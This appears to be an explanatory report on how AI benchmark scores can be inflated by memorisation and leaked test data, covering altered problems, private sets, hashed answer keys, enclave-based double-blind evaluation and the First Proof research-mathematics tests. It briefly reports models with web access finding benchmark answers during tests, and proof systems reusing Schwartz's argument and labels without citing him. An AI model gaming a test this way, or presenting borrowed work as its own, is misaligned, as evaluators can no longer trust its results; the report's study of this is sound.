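*New numbers may be harder.* Problem writers tend to choose numbers that work out neatly. One MATH problem in RV-Bench has a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26. A new version has short sides of 16 and 10, so the longest side is √356, and the model must round its answer to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their versions by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors, so harder arithmetic probably explains only part of their results.

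Large numbers are a bigger problem in the 2024 functional benchmark. In one original problem, two wheels labelled with single-digit numbers are spun, and the task is to find the probability that the product is a two-digit even number. The new versions can have five-digit labels and involve ten-digit products. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some versions contain unreasonably large numbers, but say these are rare.

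*Some versions are faulty.* A more serious mistake in the same program is that its text always describes the first wheel as having four sections, but the printed code can give it as many as five extra labels. GPT-4 replied that none of the new versions it received had a solution. The researchers concluded that its correct answer to the original had been spurious, but "no solution" is a sensible reply when a question describes a wheel with four sections and then lists seven labels.

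Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their questions into 50 sets of 100 and found it striking how much scores differed between sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Chance alone can explain gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 percentage points, and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 18 points.

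21 of the 25 models tended to do better on the original questions than on the new ones, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. This could be due to contamination, as the researchers suggest. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would do better on them whether or not they had seen them before.

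Random errors also inflate the reasoning gap, because a model has to get every version right, but they can't explain most of the observed gap. If a model solves each version independently with probability p, whether or not the version is familiar, its gap with three new versions is 1 − p³. With p = 0.75, that is 58%, about the same as GPT-4's, but the gap with a single new version would be only 25%. Srivastava and colleagues found that one new version produced nearly the full gap. Random errors also raise the memorisation score. A model that solves 80% of puzzles, with independent errors on the original and the changed version, gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorised anything.

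Looking at which problems a model fails can help identify memorisation. DeepSeek-R1 got about 43 of the 575 new versions of MATH problems in RV-Bench wrong. For seven problems, it solved the original but at most one of the five new versions, so these seven account for at least 28 of the errors. Random errors would rarely cluster like this. R1 may have memorised the seven originals, but faulty answer keys or numbers that made the new versions much harder would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require reading the new versions.

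*The new problems may take more work to solve.* In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept the string if they end in one of their designated states. The researchers used 90 problems whose solutions are online and 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new ones by hand and generated the other 120 by drawing random automata and deriving a formula for the strings each one accepts.

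| Model | Public problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |

The researchers took the drop as evidence that the models relied mainly on memorisation. But they rated 41% of the new problems as hard and did not show that the public ones were equally difficult. In their own example, the public exercise asks for an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. In the new version, the fourth-to-last letter must be a, and "bb" must not appear before any a. All three models solved the public exercise and failed the new one. The researchers describe the reasoning required as similar, but the smallest automaton for the public exercise has 8 states, while the new version needs 17.

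Prompting Gemini to try four standard methods of construction also raised its score on the new problems from 29.3% to 54.0%. Gemini could evidently solve many of the problems it had failed at first, so its original score understated its ability to solve new problems.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues make a similar comparison in *BeyondBench*. They report that models scoring over 90% on benchmarks such as GSM8K get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and conclude that the older scores overestimate reasoning. But the generated tasks come from their hardest group, which includes Sudoku and graph colouring. These tasks are so different from school word problems that the gap in scores is weak evidence of memorisation.

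*People may also do worse on altered problems.* Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a change of names wouldn't so strongly affect a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any pupils. LingOly-TOO included a randomised study with people, whose scores differed much less between the original and respelled puzzles than the models' did. That makes it unlikely that the respelled puzzles are simply harder to read, and supports the view that models benefit from knowing the languages.

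### Wrong answers that reveal a pattern

The mistake a model makes can be more informative than its score. In one version of a GSM-Symbolic question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Harder arithmetic can't explain this, because the models did the unnecessary subtraction correctly. They seem to have followed a pattern in which every number in a word problem is used in the calculation. This is good evidence of template recall on that question, although pupils accustomed to school problems may make the same mistake.

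The researchers also tried including in the prompt eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant sentence. This didn't much help the stronger models they tested, but some weaker models improved considerably. The effect depends so much on the model that one model's failure to improve doesn't justify a conclusion about language models in general.

Evaluators can also make a question unsolvable and see whether a model still gets it right. LingOly-TOO removed the context needed to solve its puzzles. Without it, OpenAI's o1-preview still answered about 7% of the questions correctly in the original spelling, but under 1% in the respelled versions. The model can't have reached those answers by working out the grammar, since the necessary examples were gone. Some may be lucky guesses, but guessing alone doesn't explain why the original spelling helped.

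### When the score doesn't drop

If a model does as well on new versions as on the originals, it probably hasn't just memorised the original answers, but it may still be using a stored template. For example, a model that has learned the formula (n − 2)/n can solve the SIXTEEN problem for any word with two Es just by counting the letters.

Developers can now train models on problem generators. Generators suit reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because they provide unlimited problems with their answers. Reasoning Gym is a public library of generators built for this purpose, and Lawrence mentions plans to use problems from RE-IMAGINE in the same way. The knights-and-knaves experiment shows how much such training can matter. An outsider who tested only the trained model could confirm that the individual puzzles were new, but could not tell whether the model had trained on that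 type of puzzle.

This limits the guarantee that BeyondBench offers. BeyondBench calculates that the chance of a corpus of up to 10¹² problems containing any particular generated problem is below 10¹²/10¹⁵, or 1 in 1,000, but this covers only exact copies. Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and the problem of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another are familiar puzzles with published solution methods, and a model may have been trained on millions of other examples of them.

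Exact copies of generated problems can still end up in a model's training data later. *BeyondBench* used the same random seed, 42, in all its experiments, and its generator is now public. The seed determines which problems the sampler draws, so anyone who runs the same version of the program with the same settings should get the same problems. If a developer trains a model on them, they no longer test whether the model can solve new problems. Evaluators can easily avoid this by using a new, secret seed each time, but the problems will still come from the same templates.

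Tools can also hide how a model got its answers. GPT-5 solved 71.8% of BeyondBench's hardest group of tasks with tools and 50.3% without them. A model that can run code may write a short solver, or recall a standard one, and run it. This tests whether the model knows which program to write more than whether it can carry out the search itself.

Changing the structure makes template recall less likely. Opedal and colleagues can make the tree of facts deeper or wider whenever models master the current problems. On one set they produced, o1-preview scored 5% and DeepSeek-R1 11%. If a later model did well on such problems, a template for a few fixed steps could not explain it. The researchers can guarantee only that their test problems differ from the examples they put in the prompt. They say the problems can always differ from those in training too, but a developer may have trained a model on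 equally deep problems from the same public code.

Srivastava and colleagues kept the programs behind their functional benchmark private and planned to publish only three new versions of each problem every quarter. Developers therefore can't run the generator, but they can work out many of the templates from the published versions. For example, anyone who has read two versions of the SIXTEEN problem could write a program in a few minutes to generate the rest.

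## Keeping test problems out of the training data

A *held-out problem* is one that somebody deliberately keeps out of the training corpus. Evaluators can hide the problems and the program that generates them, write a new version of a public test, use problems newer than the model, or ask about events that haven't happened yet. All of these methods depend on assumptions about what the developer could have seen.

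### Private test sets

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the sizes of the four sets of tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

| Set | Tasks | Use | Who can see the tasks |
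|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Building and training systems | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Measuring progress during development | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | Testing commercial models over the internet | The organisers and, potentially, the companies that run the models |
| Private | 120 | Ranking competition entries | The organisers |

The organisers rank competition entries by running each program on computers without an internet connection, so the private tasks never reach the competitors or a developer's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes these tasks as theoretically free from leakage. That assumes the organisers' files are secure and nobody who has seen the tasks passes them on. A few outsiders have seen them, because the organisers confirmed that at least two members of the public could solve each task.

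*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. If the set didn't leak, the programs can't have reached this score by exact recall, but they could still have used template recall, because competitors can train them on the 1,000 public tasks and on any others they invent.

ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games with no stated rules, makes template recall harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games are only a demonstration and don't cover all the mechanics of the private ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026.

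Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks gives only a rough indication of overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public evaluation set, which its developer had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The paper takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, however, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for each score and 5.6 for the difference, so the result is consistent with anything from no overfitting to a true gap of about 14 points.

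Scores can also leak information even when nobody sees the questions. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model to a private test with 120 tasks and publishes only the best result. If the versions make independent errors, that result will be about 8 points too high on average. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing every score.

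### The dispute over FrontierMath

A company may also have access to the private test set used to evaluate its model. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and kept nearly all of them private. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure of the partnership, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

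Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Comparing results on these with results on the rest is a sensible check, but it would only reveal a large advantage, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of 6 points.

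### Rewritten twins of a public test

If a public test may have leaked, evaluators can write a new test that is as similar as possible and keep it private. They can then estimate how much the leak inflated a model's score by subtracting its score on the new test from its score on the public one. This works only if the two tests are equally hard.

GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote in 2024, is an early example. It contains 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. Human annotators solved about as many problems from each set in 15 minutes. When asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K,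 but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024). They call the twin a *retro-holdout*, because they write it after the original test is already public. It has to pass four checks:

- people can't tell which set a question comes from;
- a model trained to tell the sets apart can't do so reliably;
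- the questions have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning;
- models trained before the original test was published do equally well on both sets.

The last check is the most useful, because the older models can't have seen either set, so a difference in their scores must come from difficulty or chance. But older models are also less capable, and they may fail the harder questions in both sets even if those in one set are much harder. A newer model could then do better on the easier set without having seen it. The researchers used a retro-holdout for one category of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that some of the 20 models they tested had scores inflated by as much as 16 points.

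A twin can also fail to reveal a leak because it copies too much of the original question. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test unrelated to ARC-AGI. The model then answered all 100 correctly, as well as 98 of the 100 reworded versions, which kept the answer options word for word. The leak had raised its score by 49 percentage points, but the comparison showed almost no difference because a model that had memorised the options could answer without the question. Rewriting the options as well would have made a better test.

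### Problems newer than the model

Evaluators don't need to keep a problem secret if it was written after the model was trained. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so evaluators can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. A coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones.

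*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a more extreme example, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the recent problems could have been harder. Evidence from dates is stronger if models whose training data ends at different times each do worse on problems published just after their own data ends, since a change in difficulty would affect all models from the same date.

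Evaluators also need to know when the training data ends. A developer's published cutoff date may apply only to the first large training run, and later training may include newer problems. When the dates of that later training are unknown, the model's release date is a safer limit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and found near-perfect results in its follow-up experiments. But two of the models, including GPT-5.5, came out after the games were public. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but they accept that a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves.

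A new competition may include problems that have appeared before. MathArena, a project by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The first problem on that exam asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70.

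The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web and found an older question on Quora that asked for which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model that had stored the solution to that question would only need to translate the new wording and add two numbers. He also found questions closely resembling other problems from the same examination. The competition date therefore doesn't show when somebody first thought of a problem. Evaluators can search for earlier versions before running a test, but a search won't find material from books or private collections that a developer may have used.

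Dated problems are useful only for models trained before the problems were published, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 among its legacy evaluations. Each new competition also has few problems. The AIME has two papers with 15 problems each, so a score of 80% across both has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

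### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

The questions in a forecasting benchmark are about events that haven't happened, so no training corpus can contain the answers. ForecastBench, introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues in 2024, uses questions from prediction markets and public data series. A model gives a probability for each event, and the researchers score the forecast once they know the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It equals (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

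A good score on a forecasting test can still come from recall. Suppose 10% of the events in a test happen. A program that answers 10% to every question gets an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. To do the same, a model needs to recall only how rarely such events happen. A model that can see the current price on a prediction market can also copy the traders' judgement. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model with these simple strategies, not just with random guessing.

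Waiting for outcomes takes months or years, so some researchers use questions about events that happened after a model's training data ended. This brings back the uncertainty about dates, and the choice of questions may also give away answers. For example, if researchers can already score a question in 2026 about whether something will happen by 2040, the answer has to be yes.

Forecasting is also a poor substitute for a mathematics test, because whether a forecast is correct depends partly on luck, and forecasting doesn't test whether a model can find a proof. Research problems with unpublished solutions, like those in the First Proof experiment, come closer to testing this, although somebody already knows the answers.

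### How a test exposes its own questions

Secret test problems can be exposed when evaluators use them. If a model's weights are public, evaluators can download it and run it on their own computers, but to test a commercial model, they usually have to send the problems to the company's servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the prompt and the model's output are normally unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so whoever controls the machine can read them.

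Truong and colleagues compare testing a commercial model with giving an ordinary exam. Students forget most questions and rarely pass them on, but every call to a commercial model sends the full question to a company that could store it. The evaluator doesn't send the answers, but the company's staff or a stronger model could work them out. A question that was new to the first model tested on it may therefore be in the next model's training data.

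Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that OpenAI's o3 was tested on ARC-AGI's semi-private set rather than the fully private one because of this risk. They call the underlying conflict a mutual privacy problem. The evaluator needs to run the model without revealing the questions, and the company wants the model evaluated without handing over the weights.

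The simplest remedy is *zero-retention access*, in which the company agrees not to keep the questions after its model has answered them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests. It still acknowledges that tasks may leak to a limited extent over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. The agreement legally binds the company, but outsiders can't confirm that it has deleted every copy, and an engineer may save a log by accident.

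Keeping a question out of training is not enough if the model can search the web. Anthropic (March 2026) and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both found that models with web access sometimes find or recover benchmark answers during a test. Evaluators should block web access or read the log of the model's actions before accepting its answers.

### Publishing only hashes of the answers

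*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes a method that makes the questions public and keeps only the answers secret. Bricman designed it for tests of dangerous knowledge, where publishing the answer key would itself be harmful, but it also keeps answer keys out of training data. It uses a *hash function*, which turns a text into a fixed-length code that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

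Several experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash answers of their own. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree, then publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. The auditor never sees the answers in readable form. To mark a model, anyone can hash its answer in the same way and compare the result with the published hash.

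Each answer is hashed together with its question, so "20%" has a different hash for each question, and nobody can prepare one table of hashes that works for all of them. Answers also have to match exactly. "12 feet" and "144 inches" have unrelated hashes, so every question needs an answer that people can write in only one way.

The method fails if the answer is easy to guess. An attacker can hash plausible answers until one matches, and a yes-or-no question takes at most two attempts. Bricman suggests using a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor, but this gives limited protection. If an attacker knows that the answer to the dolphin problem is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, trying all 101 possibilities takes about 1 hour and 41 minutes. A list of 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand.

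A language model can make the search much faster by suggesting likely answers first. Bricman acknowledges this weakness and offers no remedy beyond slow hashing and a separate code for each question. He also points out that a model that narrows the possibilities to a few candidates already has some of the knowledge in question.

Hashing has a further limitation for a test of reasoning because the questions are public. A developer could ask mathematicians to solve them, use the hashes to check the answers, and train a model on the solutions.

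### The double-blind pilot

*Secure hardware* can protect both the questions and the weights. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). One set of prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another unreleased set, about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

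The tests ran in an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with a key derived from this number. The company and the evaluator each check the signed hash against that of the software they expect, and send in the weights and prompts only if the two match. They must also approve each other's code before it runs. One of them starts the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other special control over it.

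Google might also want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but an evaluator needs to know that this code can't copy the prompts and send them elsewhere. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if a program first confirms that these parts use only approved functions, such as matrix multiplication, none of which can open a network connection or otherwise send data out.

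The table shows who could see what, based on the technical report and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote the software for coordinating the tests.

| Organisation | What it contributed | Prompts and responses | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Could not see them | Could see them |
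| AVERI, a non-profit evaluator | Handling of the MLCommons prompts and marking of the responses | Could see those from its own test | Could not see them |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts | Could see those from its own test | Could not see them |

The evaluators still had to trust Google. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but the cloud provider here was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published code. Part of Gemini's code was proprietary and too difficult to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew of this problem and accepted it.

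Google therefore couldn't have kept the prompts through an ordinary logging mistake, but the set-up doesn't prove that Google couldn't have obtained them deliberately. This is still clearly better than a promise to delete them, because accidental leaks are probably much more common than deliberate ones. MLCommons could also reuse the private prompts to test another model later, with much less fear that the first test had exposed them.

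The pilot's prompts measured harmful output, not reasoning, and the technical report describes the method without giving scores. The same procedure would work for mathematics problems, but the enclave protects them only once they enter it. It provides no evidence about what the model learned earlier, which would require a proof about the training corpus. A hash of the software also doesn't show that the weights are the ones the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for evaluation and release another.

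The computing overhead is under 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. Legal agreements and code review take more effort. The pilot ran on a single H100 processor, whereas the largest models need many processors working together, each with the same protection.

### Whether private tests last longer

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer rank them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. It concluded that evaluators shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

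For each benchmark with n questions, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by the gap's estimated standard error. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with that error. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

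The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, but this one divides by √n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. With 1,000 questions and scores of 90% and 86%, S is 0.79 (high saturation), but dividing by n would make it 0.0005 (very low). When Akhtar and colleagues divided by n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking remained similar. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

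The result for private tests is weak because the sample contains 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If private benchmarks had the same 48% chance of being highly saturated as the whole sample, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was highly saturated, so even that result would have been inconclusive. The study found no evidence that secrecy delays saturation, but it can't rule out a large effect.

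A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close together to rank the best programs. This may soon happen to the private set of ARC-AGI-2, on which four teams passed 85% in 2026. Saturation is different from contamination, because it could happen without any tasks leaking if the programs have become better at solving such puzzles. A contaminated benchmark can still separate models if some have memorised more of it than others. A private set protects the meaning of a score, and may do so even if it saturates as quickly as a public one.

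### Private content with a public design

The public has to trust whoever runs a private test. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring rules private, but publishing a statement of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that its scores measure it.

They take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as a model. Its organisers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so students can't memorise the questions and outsiders can still judge whether the test is useful. Truong and colleagues note that, by contrast, a company that writes a secret benchmark and also sells services to the developers it ranks has a reason to favour its customers, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it does.

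This is a good division, but mistakes in the answer key are still a problem. Errors can survive internal review, as they did in MathConstruct, and outside researchers can't look for them when the questions are secret. Benchmark makers could let independent reviewers see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old questions after replacing them.

The public design should also include who paid for the benchmark and who has seen the questions. For FrontierMath, this information would have mattered more to readers in December 2024 than the problems, and Epoch could have published it without revealing them.

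## Testing on unpublished and unsolved problems

FrontierMath's problems were private, but OpenAI had access to most of the answers. Research mathematics offers questions whose answers only a few people have seen, because mathematicians regularly prove small results that stay in unfinished drafts for months. It also offers open questions, which nobody has solved as far as specialists know.

If a model solves an unpublished or unsolved problem, it can't have recalled a published solution, however large or secret its training corpus is. The evaluator has to trust mathematicians who say they kept a proof private, or specialists who believe no proof exists, but doesn't need the developer to disclose the corpus. These problems are therefore the strongest held-out tests available, though they don't show how much of a proof the model took from published work on similar problems.

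### First Proof's first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a project by research mathematicians who observed that models had become so good at searching the literature and reformulating questions that it was hard to separate solving from searching. They therefore chose ten questions from their own research that they had solved in about five pages or less and had never discussed in public. One question is whether every network has a large group of nodes whose links to one another are, in a precise sense, only a small part of the whole network. Because the solutions weren't online, models could search the web freely.

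The group published the questions on 6 February 2026 with encrypted answers, and planned to release the answers a week later. They had already tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They read OpenAI's terms as allowing the company to keep a chat for longer once it had removed the link to the user.

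According to The Sociable, the models wrote confident proofs of all ten results in the organisers' own tests, but only two were correct. Anyone could then try the questions, and nobody checked how much help a model received. OpenAI passed work back and forth between an internal model and ChatGPT, and for some problems it had people choose the best of several attempts to submit. It acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and an expert can recognise a correct one, choosing the best of three raises the chance to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

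### The second batch

The organisers ran all the tests for the second batch themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors for unpublished results with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors also had to state in advance what was new in their proof and how hard they thought the problem was, and they agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero-retention access.

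In April, contributors used such access to try their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because a model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature, and a model's search found a reference from which the answer to the other followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems.

Because of this screening, the results don't show what share of ordinary research problems a model can solve. The screening also can't guarantee that no similar proof exists, since a model may fail to find one in half an hour. One of the systems in the final test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, wasn't used in the screening because it wasn't available with zero data retention.

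First Proof tested four systems on its own rented machines, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a simple prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised proofs and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

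Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this total combines the results of all four systems. The editors gave ProofCouncil six passes, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness five each, and the Princeton harness one. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of server errors, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best score at "six or seven".

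Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The claim about training data is slightly too strong. The contributors kept their own solutions off the internet, but the models may still have been trained on related material.

### A translated proof

Problem 2 shows how much related material can matter. A Möbius band is made by giving a paper strip a half-twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that a strip 1 centimetre wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) centimetres long to form a smooth band that doesn't stretch or pass through itself. The question goes back at least to 1962. Schwartz worked on it on and off for about four years and published his proof in 2025.

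For First Proof, Schwartz asked for the same limit in a different setting. The strip is now made of triangles, and each triangle may change shape when the strip is mapped into space, provided that its side on the edge of the strip gets shorter and its other two sides get longer. His theorem doesn't apply to such maps. A system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and adapt it. He wrote that a correct proof unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

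The three systems that passed all adapted Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older authors on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz. ChatGPT cited him only as background for another part of the proof. The Princeton harness tried to apply his theorem directly and failed, because the theorem covers only bands that don't stretch.

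The three successful systems did more than recall a template, because they had to adapt the argument to a different kind of map. ProofCouncil also constructed a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the reviewers. But the systems' success is little evidence that they could have found the central idea. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. An evaluator who knew only that the solution was unpublished could easily mistake a quick adaptation of that proof for a solution that would take years to find.

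The copied labels don't show when a system encountered the paper. Systems could download some papers on the test machines, so a system may have read Schwartz's proof during the test instead of remembering it from training. First Proof published the systems' logs, which may help to show which happened.

The reviewers also needed to know the literature well to notice the borrowing. One of them was evidently Schwartz himself, who found it "pretty shocking" that a system had cited other papers but not his. An idea is harder to recognise when a model has expressed it in its own words. On Problem 1, reviewers thought it reasonably likely that two systems had drawn on work by the logician Turetsky, but couldn't establish this.

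### A different proof

On Problem 5, ProofCouncil found a proof that the contributors didn't have. The problem concerns an equation that one can picture as a string with fixed ends. Random noise constantly shakes the string, which gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether more than one probability distribution over the string's shapes can stay the same over time. The push is so concentrated that the usual methods don't work. Three specialists needed four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one such distribution.

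ProofCouncil used the stochastic sewing lemma, a published tool for adding up irregular random contributions, to bound the total effect of the push. It then showed that any set of shapes with probability zero for the unpushed string in equilibrium also has probability zero for the pushed string at any later time. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument. The contributors had also used the lemma, but differently, and their intermediate result was somewhat weaker than ProofCouncil's. All three reviewers rated the proof essentially flawless.

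Even if the contributors' draft had leaked, copying it would not have produced this proof, so the proof is much better evidence of reasoning than the solutions to Problem 2. The individual tools it uses were already in the literature, which makes it an example of the new combinations of procedures described at the beginning of this report.

ProofCouncil relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which had failed Problem 5 when it worked alone. In that attempt, the model cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, although it holds only for almost every one. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313, compared with $11 for the model alone. Each system made only one attempt, so the difference in results may be due to the harness or to chance.

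Relevant published work doesn't always help a model. For Problem 3, the contributors' main idea was to connect a question about probabilities with an almost 40-year-old conjecture that has published partial results. ProofCouncil wrote down a criterion that is essentially a case of this conjecture, but didn't connect the two. Its solution passed using other results, some of them new. All four systems solved Problem 7, even though it used a definition that its contributors had only recently invented. A new problem isn't necessarily hard, and the contributors needed only a few hours to solve this one.

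### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. About 30 specialists again graded the anonymised answers, this time scoring correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, so giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

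The table combines the list of systems in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) with results quoted in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Main models | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
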